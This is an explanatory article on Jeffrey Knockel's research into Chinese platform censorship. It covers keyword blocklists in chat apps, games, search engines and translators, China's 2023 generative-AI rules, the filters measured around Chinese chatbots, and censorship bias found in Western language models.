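# Jeffrey Knockel's research and what censorship in Chinese AI reveals about state control

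## What Knockel found in Chinese apps and search engines

China's national firewall blocks foreign websites, but most of what people in China write to each other or search for stays on domestic services and never reaches it. Internet companies that operate in China censor their own services because Chinese law holds a company responsible for what its users post or its service produces, an arrangement called intermediary liability. Since 2023 several of these companies have also run chatbots, and researchers have begun to ask whether the state controls AI in the same way.

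Jeffrey Knockel, a computer scientist, has spent more than a decade extracting the censorship rules used by Chinese apps and search engines. Bowdoin College lists him as an assistant professor, and the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory that studies technology and human rights, lists him as a research fellow. He writes that companies "should be accountable for every time that they violate a user's rights".

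### The argument

In *Missing Links*, Knockel, Kato and Dirks (2023) trace the companies' duties through four sets of Chinese rules from 1997 to 2020. The rules ban subversion and pornography, as well as things like "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch". A company that polices its service too loosely risks a fine or the loss of its business licence. Regulators also publish the number of complaints about prohibited content on each platform. Weibo, a microblogging site, drew 53 million in 2021.

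Knockel's work supports a broader argument about AI. The version here is a reconstruction from his research, and the wording and order are not his:

1. The Chinese state sets broad duties about content and holds companies liable for meeting them.
2. Companies write and run their own censorship rules to meet those duties.
3. The same companies, under the same kind of duties, now run chatbots.
4. Chatbots in China should therefore show company-run filters like those in chat and search. Training is a second and separate route for control, because a model can absorb censorship from its training with no filter acting.

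In 2023, Knockel and his co-authors hypothesised that specially designed queries could expose the political rules that Baidu's or Microsoft's chatbots would apply in China to comply with the law. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, Amed and Knockel (2025) warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce output that aligns with the state.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Developers call this first stage of training pre-training. They then train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, and later by rewarding the answers they prefer. The model mostly learns to refuse certain requests during this further training. Trained behaviour is what a model says or refuses to say because of its training. A filter is software outside the model. An input filter blocks a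 question before the model answers it, and an output filter stops or removes an answer while the model is writing it or afterwards.

A company that faces fines has good reason to want both trained refusals and filters outside the model. Trained refusals are unreliable because the same model can answer differently from one attempt to the next, and users find wordings that get round its training. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues make this point in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* and report outside filters in five Chinese chatbot services. But the reason to expect such filters comes from the older measurements, which began with a chat program.

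### TOM-Skype and WeChat

TOM-Skype was the Chinese version of Skype, a joint venture between Skype and the Chinese company TOM Online. Knockel, Crandall and Saia showed in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures* (2011) that its chat filter ran largely on the user's device. Each copy of the program came with an encrypted keyword list and downloaded at least one more list from TOM's servers. In the older versions, a message that matched a keyword never appeared in the chat window, and an outgoing one never left the device. Versions 5.0 and 5.1 checked only incoming messages.

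Because the lists were stored on the device, the researchers could get all of them. For the older versions, they redirected the program's download requests to their own server and sent it lists they had chosen. They repeatedly halved the list until they found the encrypted entry for an English swear word they knew the program blocked, then used that entry to work out the cipher. The decrypted lists contained obscenities, names of dissidents and whole phrases from online instructions for the 2011 "Jasmine" protests, including the street corners where people planned to meet.

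All but one of the tested versions of the program also reported matching messages to a TOM server, and the older ones included the sender's username. Version 5.1 had an additional list of 158 keywords that triggered a report without blocking the message. Most of these keywords named demolition sites in Beijing, where residents had reportedly lost their homes to new construction.

Researchers cannot tell from one company's keyword list whether the company wrote it or received it from the government. Citizen Lab's *China Chats* (2013) compared lists from two rival chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, which Knockel and others had downloaded over more than a year and a half. The programs shared 138 of 4,256 unique keywords, or 3.2%, an overlap that is hard to reconcile with a common government list. The team suggested instead that the authorities give companies general guidelines and some freedom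 in carrying them out.

WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, was harder to study because it filters text on the company's servers, so researchers have to send text and see what gets through. According to a history by Ablove and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues showed in 2016 that WeChat blocks combinations of keywords as well as single ones. In Knockel's later work, a keyword combination is a set of one or more strings that triggers censorship when all of them appear in a text. A censorship rule consists of a keyword combination and the action the platform takes when a text matches it.

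Knockel and colleagues illustrate this with the combination "Xi + Jinping + gif". WeChat treats its combinations as unordered, so the three strings can stand anywhere in a message and may even overlap. Other systems could require a fixed order, or a fixed order without overlap, as a common kind of text-matching pattern does. The same message can then pass on one platform and fail on another:

| Message | Any order | Fixed order, overlap allowed | Fixed order, no overlap |
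|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping gif | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| gif of Xi Jinping | blocked | passes | passes |
| Xi Jinpingif | blocked | blocked | passes |
| Xi gif | passes | passes | passes |

For search engines, the team assumed that the strings in a rule had to appear in a fixed order but could overlap. This was the cautious choice because several ordered rules can represent one unordered rule, but unordered rules can't represent an ordered one. The assumption can inflate the rule count, though, since three strings have six possible orders and a single unordered rule may appear in the data as several.

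### Two hundred games and no master list

Two chat programs are a small sample, and some political scientists had offered a rival account, in which Chinese censorship was centralised and the choice of what to remove reflected the Communist Party's strategy. In *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2017) tested this account on games, which filter player chat and usernames and often carry their keyword lists inside the app. Games are also closely regulated. According to Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), publishers must submit their blocklists to regulators for inspection.

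The researchers collected 836 popular games from a Chinese app store and found 132 keyword lists in 113 of them, with 152,114 unique keywords. They scored the similarity of each pair of lists and tested whether scores were higher when the two games had something in common. If city or provincial officials decided what to block, games from the same city should have similar lists. If regulators gave instructions at approval, lists should be similar among games approved around the same time. Many of the games shared no publisher or developer with any other, so the team repeated the test on 574 games from five large publishers and eight large developers. The table gives the correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

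| What two games had in common | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's city | −0.014 | not reported |
| Developer's city | −0.007 | not reported |
| Genre | −0.013 | not reported |
| Similar approval date | 0.16 | −0.056 |
| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |

City and genre did not predict how similar two games' blocklists were. Approval date seemed to matter in the first sample, but the effect vanished in the second. Only publisher and developer predicted similarity in both samples, and chance would produce links that strong less than one time in a thousand. In Citizen Lab's summary of the study, Knockel concluded that the government leaves companies to choose what they block, a responsibility that is "really just pushed down" to them. The correlations are small, though, and most of the variation between lists comes from something other than who made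 the game.

### Eight search platforms

*Missing Links* is the largest of these studies. It covers three web search engines (Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing), four social platforms (Weibo, the video services Douyin and Bilibili, and the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao) and the online shop Jingdong. Only Bing is run by a non-Chinese company. The study found more than 60,000 unique censorship rules across the eight. Some rules block a search totally, so the user gets no results. Others block it partially, so a search engine shows only approved websites, mostly state-approved news, and a social platform shows only posts from verified accounts. With partial blocking, the user sees a normal page of results and has little reason to suspect censorship.

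An empty results page can mean either that the search was censored or that there was nothing to find. To distinguish the two, the team built queries that should always return results. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the string they were testing. Because pages containing "microsoft" exist, an empty page meant that the string had triggered a censorship rule. To detect partial blocking, they limited the same search to microsoft.com, which was unlikely to be on any list of approved sources.

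Researchers can find that a string triggers censorship without knowing why. In 2022, after a heated public exchange between Xi Jinping and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, the journalist Wenhao Ma found that Weibo was censoring searches for "Trudeau", for his Chinese nickname "little potato", and for the English word "potato". Weibo censored "potato" because it contains "pot", a slang word for marijuana, though the three blocks together looked like a single political decision.

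The team's isolation algorithm is designed to prevent this mistake by cutting text away and testing whether the remainder still triggers censorship. Given "potato", it would drop the second half and find "pot" still blocked. It would then cut further and find that "po" passes, so "t" must be the last letter of the keyword. Trimming from the front in the same way would leave "pot". If the keyword doesn't trigger censorship alone, the algorithm searches the remaining text for the next keyword in the combination. The researchers retested each result twice over the following hours because the platforms sometimes behaved inconsistently.

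They ran three kinds of text through this procedure. The first was 18,863 names of notable people from Wikipedia, of which at least one platform censored 1,054. Most of these were political, but some were accidents of the "potato" kind. Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for Winnie (the Pooh), a common way of mocking Xi. The second was a database of 505,903 keywords from censorship lists that researchers had already found in other products, which yielded 60,774 unique keyword combinations. Testing known keywords is efficient, but it mostly finds content that other products have also censored. The third was news articles, which the team tested continuously from January 2023 and which helped to find censorship that the lists missed. By April Baidu was blocking "arrest warrant + Putin + Xi Jinping", a rule it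 must have added after the International Criminal Court issued its warrant on 17 March.

The comparison between Baidu and Bing drew the most attention. Baidu had more rules, but Bing's political rules affected more results. Baidu's partial-blocking rules included 559 keyword combinations containing 习, the character for Xi's surname, many of them puns or insults. Bing had only one such rule, the character alone, so it applied to every query containing 习, including searches for an actress named Xi Xue.

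To compare breadth, Knockel and his co-authors gave each censored keyword combination an impact score, the number of web pages containing all its keywords. They took the counts from Bing in Canada, which to their knowledge did not apply Chinese political censorship to search results. By this measure, Bing censored more broadly than Baidu on political and religious topics, while Baidu censored more broadly on pornography, illicit goods and other crime. The score is a rough proxy because it counts pages rather than searches. Xi Jinping's surname, 习, also appears in the everyday Chinese word for studying, so a good part of Bing's political total may come from pages with no political content. The censorship still restricts users in China, whether or not the pages are political. The finding is also evidence against the hope that a foreign company would resist the censors better than a local one.

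### Filters around a machine-learning system

All these rules work by matching strings. In 2023 Knockel and colleagues wrote that they had not previously seen a platform use machine learning to censor political content in real time. They thought this was probably because such a system would need a low rate of false alarms and daily updates on what had become sensitive. Pornography changes more slowly and is easier to define. On Bing they did find four total blocks that made no sense as keyword rules, including one that contained the word "you" four times, and they suspected that these came from a classifier trained to detect sexual queries.

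Of the services Knockel has studied, online translators are the most like chatbots, because a machine-learning model produces the text and the company filters it. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) tested the translation services of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. They found that all five censored translations, and they identified more than 10,000 censorship rules. When text matches a rule, the service typically removes the line or sentence containing it, or the entire translation. Only Alibaba notified users of the censorship.

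According to notes on the full paper in Lantern's corpus of censorship research, Alibaba and Bing checked only what the user typed. Baidu and Tencent applied one set of rules to both the input and the translation, while Youdao had a different set for each. Chatbots are surrounded by the same kinds of input and output filters, and these companies were running them on machine-written text. The notes also describe a sign of machine learning at Youdao. Some of its apparent rules repeated the same character six times or strung together fragments that no person would write, yet they consistently triggered censorship, the same pattern found with Bing's suspected pornography classifier. But in the sample of 286 rules from all five services, most were political and only one concerned erotic content. The 2023 explanation may therefore have been out of date a year later, at least for one company.

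### Who decides what to block

The measurements consistently show that no master list governs censorship on Chinese platforms. The state's role is harder to infer from them. Companies' lists may differ because the state has delegated the work, because companies are guessing at what could get them into trouble, or because they have business reasons of their own.

Delegation and caution are hard to separate because delegation produces caution. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, point out that an official blocklist would protect companies, which could leave up anything not on it. Without one, a company that is unsure what is forbidden has reason to block anything that might be. The China scholar Perry Link has compared this kind of control to an anaconda coiled in a chandelier, which rarely needs to strike. Sun's *Delegated Censorship* likewise treats variation between platforms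 as a product of the system, which saves the state money and effort. Bing's single-character rule would fit this account because it is easy to write and very safe for the company, although the data don't show why Microsoft chose it.

Some entries on the lists have little to do with the state. The game lists included the titles of competing games, and Jingdong blocked "Dog East", a joke mocking the company. Companies can also have a commercial reason to censor less, because lively content keeps users. Batke and Edelson cite the political scientist Blake Miller, who found from Weibo's internal logs that platforms sometimes disobey directives for this reason. The government evidently does not fully trust the platforms. In 2020 the internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would post banned material on commercial platforms and test how they responded.

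The authorities also give direct orders. In August 2023 they told platforms to remove the songs, lyrics and merchandise of a band called Slap. A similar order may explain a finding in *Missing Links*. Of the 18,863 names, Baidu and Sogou each totally blocked only the same two, Xi Jinping's daughter and a mixed martial artist called Xu Xiaodong. *Missing Links* describes this match as beyond coincidence. But there are other possible explanations. Software developers have taken blocklists with them to new employers, and companies can buy ready-made censorship systems. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, analyse an automated system that a leading Chinese company developed and sells.

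Delegation and commercial caution both seem to shape the censorship. Liability to the state explains why every platform censors and why they all target much the same political subjects. The companies' own choices explain most of the differences in wording and breadth. But the text of a single rule does not show whether an official demanded it, an employee thought of it or a programmer copied it from an old job, and it seldom shows when the rule came into force.

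Extracted rules also don't show what human censors remove. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes a growing market for outsourced human censors, with the work moving from the coast to less developed inland regions. Companies posted more than 1.7 million job advertisements for this work between 2015 and 2022. A search that matches no rule may still return no results because a censor has already deleted the posts.

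## China's 2023 rules and the filters around Chinese chatbots

China's main regulation on chatbots is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including a company that only sells access to its model through a programming interface. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

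The central duty is to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a list of twelve official virtues that includes patriotism and harmony. In practice, this mostly means that a service may not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, promotes obscenity or spreads "fake and harmful information". Search engines and chat apps were already subject to much the same broad bans, and the Measures name no forbidden person, event or word.

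On the older platforms, companies were mostly responsible for what their users posted. The Measures hold a chatbot's provider responsible as the producer of whatever the chatbot writes, including text that nobody at the company has seen.

A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating or transmitting it, or remove it. It must then correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. The duties on training data are milder. Developers must use lawful sources, take steps to make the data more true, accurate, objective and diverse, and give clear rules to the people who label it.

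Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, takes the Measures to mean that developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and build strong output filters. The text requires less than that. It doesn't mention filters, and its demand for diverse data could even be read as a reason to include such material. But regulators can make a provider explain where its training data came from, and they can suspend its service if it refuses to make corrections, so a cautious company has reason to do both.

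Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. They file the algorithm with the national regulator and the generative AI service with its provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The provider of an app that only calls someone else's filed model registers the app with the local office instead. By 31 October 2026 providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to a notice from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had filed 748 services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

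The regulator also pursues services that break the rules. By July 2026, the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign targeted abuses of AI in general, so the figure does not measure political censorship.

### A standard with numbers in it

A technical standard turns broad duties, such as upholding socialist values, into things an assessor can count, such as a list of 10,000 keywords. This makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies. The first version appeared in February 2024, and the current one, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are among the regulated companies, helped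 to draft it alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of socialist values, from inciting subversion to promoting pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the others are commercial violations or harms to individuals. A provider should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight violations and 100 for each form of discrimination, which accounts for only 2,500 of the 10,000. The standard doesn't supply the keywords, so each company has to choose its own, as it did for chat and search.

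The standard also sets three tests of what the model says:

| Test | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

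The third test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that is silent about China should fail. But this test may be easy to pass. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, points out that companies most likely write the questions themselves. A model could then pass while refusing many harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

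The 90% test pushes companies towards training because the standard applies it to the model's original output, before any other processing. An output filter can't help a company pass, so the model itself must have learned to give acceptable answers. The rules on training data have the same effect. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a developer must sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer must then filter all the remaining data before training.

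Other duties suggest the use of software outside the model. Providers must use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal input, and must suspend users who keep entering it. The clearest duty on output comes from the Measures, which require providers to stop or remove illegal content. The standard explicitly requires a keyword check on answers only for models that run on the user's own device.

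It is unclear how strictly regulators apply these requirements. The detailed test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the editors of the English translation doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry. CEIAS, however, treats passing the tests as a condition for launching a service.

### Five chatbots and 240 questions

The rules give companies reason to filter both the model's input and its output. The study by Ablove and colleagues is the most direct test of whether companies did so and whether the older methods carried over. The team compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese information controls, and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, before the current standard came out, they put these 240 questions to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's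 Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each service every question five times, each time in a new chat with web search available.

The team recorded what each server sent to the browser and compared it with what the page displayed. The differences and the error messages in the data showed whether a block had happened and at which stage.

Qwen first runs each question through an input filter. If the question fails, the server returns an error marked "input" and stops. If it passes, the service may search the web, which it did for 98% of the questions that passed. The model then writes its answer, and the server sends it to the browser a few words at a time. One of the questions, "Who is the leader of China?", passed the input filter, and the server sent a complete answer that named Xi Jinping. But the user saw a connection error, with a warning that "output text data may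 contain inappropriate content".

The model gave a correct answer that is no secret in China, and a filter outside the model then hid it. There was little reason to censor the answer for its meaning, so Xi's name probably triggered the filter. His name also appears in many of the search rules in *Missing Links*.

Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi blocked some questions at the search stage, but Qwen did not. All three sometimes stopped after the search results had arrived but before the answer began. Baidu-Chat also sometimes stopped earlier, after announcing what it would search for but before returning any results. Searching brings in text that the companies do not control. Of the 33 websites that the services returned most often, the national firewall blocks seven, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Among questions that passed its input filter, DeepSeek answered 22% when it had searched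 and 88% when it had not. The retrieved pages may have made its answers more sensitive, or DeepSeek may have searched more often when the question was already sensitive.

The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once, at any stage.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
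| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The study counted filter actions but not refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low total does not show that it answered the other 226 questions freely. A heavily censored model could have an output filter that rarely acts, because a model that has learned to give cautious answers leaves less for the filter to remove.

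### What the filters seem to look for

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

A fixed keyword list would behave like this, because the text of the question is the same every time. Ablove and colleagues also found that every question blocked at input contained at least one keyword combination that triggered the filter by itself. The rules Knockel extracted from search engines work the same way. But a trained classifier can also classify the same text the same way every time, so consistency alone doesn't show that the filter uses a keyword list.

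The differences between languages are better evidence that the filters use keywords. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified as in Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, yet the service usually answered both in full in Chinese. A filter based on meaning ought to treat a question and its translation more or less alike. Separate keyword lists for each language could easily produce these differences.

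Output blocking was far less consistent. Across the services, 349 queries triggered an output block at least once, but only 29 did so in all five runs. (The total exceeds 240 because more than one service could block the same question.) Even a filter with fixed rules can produce this inconsistency, because the model words its answer differently each time and the filter stops only the versions that contain something on its list.

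The exceptions fit that explanation. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in every language, and almost any answer to that question has to include Xi's name. Baidu-Chat just as regularly blocked its answer to a question about tensions between the United States and China, and answers to that question tend to mention the South China Sea. The input and output filters may also share entries, since the phrase "Great Firewall" triggered both on Kimi. The study can't rule out that some output filters are themselves erratic. Researchers would need to test this by running one fixed answer through the same filter several times.

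Output filters also have to work quickly, because checking a whole answer before displaying it would keep the user waiting. If a service displays the words as they arrive, it may have to remove them later. DeepSeek and Qwen had typically sent almost the entire answer before it was blocked, and Kimi had sent less. In an example from Ablove and colleagues' conference slides, Qwen retrieved pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch about mass surveillance in China. It then wrote several sentences about the state's monitoring systems, including one that mentioned arbitrary detentions in Xinjiang, before the warning replaced them.

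Baidu-Chat's output blocks were harder to notice. Its server sent the full answer, but the page displayed only the beginning and gave no error message. When asked about the Cultural Revolution, it displayed one sentence about China's transformation from an agricultural to an industrial civilisation. The hidden part described Mao Zedong as the country's absolute ruler until his death.

### Compared with chat and search

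Chatbot filtering in China resembles censorship on older platforms in many ways. Each company runs its own filters, and Baidu-Chat blocks 13 times as many questions as Doubao. But the filters all block certain subjects, such as Tiananmen. Baidu-Chat's shortened answers are hard to notice, like partial blocking on a search engine.

The main difference is that a chatbot service must censor its own writing, while chat apps and search engines filter other people's. A machine translation stays close to what the user typed, but a chatbot can give a forbidden answer to a harmless question, so checking the question isn't enough. Most blocks at Baidu-Chat (79%) and DeepSeek (62%) were on the chatbot's output, while most at Qwen (74%) and Doubao (89%) were on the user's input.

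The state's role has also become more specific. Companies still choose the keywords, but the state now sets a minimum number of them, a schedule for updates and a pass mark for the model. Ablove and colleagues found that Qwen attaches topic labels to questions it has not blocked, and one of the labels is the official phrase "Core Socialist Values".

### Newer models

The study covers one week and five services. Eighty questions are too few to map a filter that may contain thousands of keywords. The team chose the questions to provoke censorship, so Baidu-Chat's result of 186 out of 240 doesn't measure how often an ordinary user meets a block. The researchers tested from the United States, with further checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and users in mainland China may get different results. The services were changing quickly. Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's models, and newer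 versions have since replaced the ones in the study.

Later measurements suggest that the filters remained in place after those versions. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models routine financial questions about extracts from company reports. Three DeepSeek models, including the newer V3.2, failed on the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company. The service returned a "Content Exists Risk" error, apparently because the company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The filter on GLM 5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, blocked questions about Ralph Lauren, whose American filing mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong.

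Moonshot's own interface blocked 20 questions to its newer model, Kimi K2.6. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive that Spörer could find. The model answered all 20 when the same requests arrived through another company's service, so the filter is in Moonshot's interface rather than the model. Spörer counted only 18 other such blocks in 23,736 attempts with Chinese-built models.

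Alibaba's cloud service has a similar filter. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how thoroughly models gather information, the filter blocked every step of a Qwen model's work on the Wikipedia articles about Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng, all former Chinese leaders. Both of these later tests used developer interfaces, which may not have the same filters as the public chatbots, and neither repeated the 80 questions.

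A repeat of the research today could find fewer blocks even if censorship had not eased, because an output filter has little to remove from an answer that already follows the official line. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), newer Qwen models refuse less often and steer their answers more. In tests by CEIAS in April 2026, Kimi K2.5 switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, even when the question concerned another country.

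## Knockel's test for censorship absorbed through training data

Filters can censor a chatbot, but the chatbot can also absorb censorship that its developer never wanted from training text that a state has already censored. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for this effect in seven models built by American companies. The paper is Knockel's only full study of language models.

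The study uses the term "sanitized content" for text that remains after state censorship. This includes text left after deletions, altered text, and text whose writers censored themselves. Censorship bias is the slant in a model's answers that comes from training on sanitized content, whether or not anyone intended it. If censors delete most criticism of a government in one language, a model trained on the remaining text has few examples of it to learn from.

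The team chose Western models because they wanted to measure unintended effects. A Chinese-built model may avoid a subject because its developer trained it to satisfy the regulator, which would hide any effect of the web text it learned from. Chinese regulators had not cleared ChatGPT or Gemini for use in mainland China, so OpenAI and Google had little reason to train them to follow Chinese rules. The study therefore can't show how Chinese companies train their own models, and Ahmed and colleagues left DeepSeek, Doubao and others to future work.

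### Sanitized text in the training data

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the training data for the models in the study. The data probably includes Common Crawl, a free archive of text from more than 250 billion web pages, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 and Meta used for Llama. The team searched the archive for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, using a list that Knockel and his co-authors had published with *Missing Links*. *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024), a short paper that proposed the larger study, reports that the archive held pages from all of them except the Macau government's website. The search shows that developers who used Common Crawl had access to sanitized text, but not how much of it they kept.

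### One question in two scripts

People in mainland China write Chinese in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but computers store the characters under different codes, so a model receives different input. Online, a larger share of Simplified text than Traditional text has been through state censorship, so censorship bias should be stronger when the question is in Simplified.

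Every question took the form "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The subjects came from four lists:

| List | Subjects | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Censored keywords | 582 | The top 1,000 entries in Citizen Lab's collected blocklists, minus unclear and redundant ones |
| Dissidents | 500 | A random sample from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners |
| Chosen subjects | 65 | Political, religious and American subjects with a history of censorship in China |
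| Neutral nouns | 491 | A random sample from an English word database, minus anything sensitive |

The neutral nouns are the control group. If answers about ordinary objects differed between the two scripts, the cause would probably be culture or the amount of training text in each script. A difference found only for the sensitive subjects would suggest censorship.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the team asked each model every question ten times in each script. They also asked in English and told the model to answer in one script or the other, which helps separate the effect of the question's language from the effect of the answer's language.

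ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, show the kind of difference the team was looking for. The Simplified answer described farming, festivals and dance, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The Traditional answer described surveillance, camps and forced indoctrination, and accused the Chinese government of genocide. On Tiananmen Square, ChatGPT mentioned the student protests of 1989 in both scripts, but only the Traditional answer mentioned troops and casualties. The team picked these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how common such differences are.

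### Four ways to measure the difference

The team's simplest measure was the number of refusals, counting both answers that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" and errors that Gemini returned. They treated a significant difference in refusals between the scripts as possible evidence of bias, whichever script had more.

For the second measure, a ready-made classifier scored how positive, negative and neutral each answer was. The team added the positive and negative scores to estimate how opinionated it was, and treated less opinionated answers in Simplified Chinese as evidence of bias. This makes sense if censorship mostly suppresses opinion, but the measure could miss propaganda, because an answer full of praise for the Communist Party would also score as opinionated.

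The third measure used CensorshipDetector, a classifier that the team built for the study and trained to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, Baidu's online encyclopedia, from articles in the Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu Baike must follow Chinese censorship law. Its editors register under their real names, reviewers check edits before publication, and pages on national leaders must cite state media. China blocks the Chinese Wikipedia, whose editors have rejected proposals to censor it in exchange for lifting the block.

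CensorshipDetector scores a text from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored). It correctly classified 99.98% of the encyclopedia articles held back from its training. In a test on news articles, it labelled 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%.

The last measure used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. The team trained embeddings on each model's answers, separately for each script, and measured how close the subjects were to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. They counted greater distance in Simplified as evidence of bias.

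### Results by model

The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. "Yes" means the sensitive subjects showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. "Nouns too" means the neutral nouns also showed it. "Nouns only" means the neutral nouns showed it but the sensitive subjects did not.

| Model | Refusals, Traditional | Refusals, Simplified | Less opinionated in Simplified | Closer to censored text in Simplified | Further from opinion words in Simplified |
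|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 | yes, nouns too | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | 282 | 220 | yes | nouns only | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 | yes, nouns too | yes | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 | no | yes | nouns only |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 | no | yes, nouns too | no |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 | yes | no | yes, nouns too |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 | no | no | yes, nouns too |

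All seven models had a significant result on at least one measure, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that they all show censorship bias. With refusals included, 17 of the 28 tests on sensitive subjects were significant, compared with 8 of 28 on the neutral nouns.

The refusals do not fit the hypothesis well. The models refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified, although most of the gap comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The difference was significant for every model except Llama 3.2, but only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so this measure may mostly reflect how American companies' safety training carries over to each script. In four of the 17 significant results, refusals were more common in Traditional.

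The embedding results are not much better. Only GPT-4o showed a difference for sensitive subjects but not for nouns, and four models tended in the opposite direction.

CensorshipDetector gave the clearest support. It classified significantly more of the Simplified Chinese answers as censored for GPT-4o and both Gemini models, but found no such difference for the neutral nouns. In the sentiment scores, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive about pro-government subjects in Simplified and more positive about dissidents in Traditional, which is hard to attribute to general writing style.

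But the detector's result was reversed for Claude. It labelled almost none of either Claude model's Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. The team had tested only for a difference in the expected direction, so they summarized this as no evidence of bias. If the detector measured only state influence, this result would mean that Claude is closer to the Chinese state's line in the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. It seems more likely that the detector was responding to something else in Claude's writing.

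The evidence was even weaker when the questions were in English. In the study's published figures, 15 of 28 tests on sensitive subjects were significant, but so were 13 of 28 on neutral nouns.

### How far censorship explains the difference

Chance doesn't explain these results. The team did not correct for the number of tests they ran, but defended this by saying that most of their results on sensitive subjects were significant. Their defense is fair, because 28 tests would produce only one or two false positives on average if there were no real differences. But eight significant results among the neutral nouns are also too many for chance, so the scripts evidently differ for reasons other than censorship.

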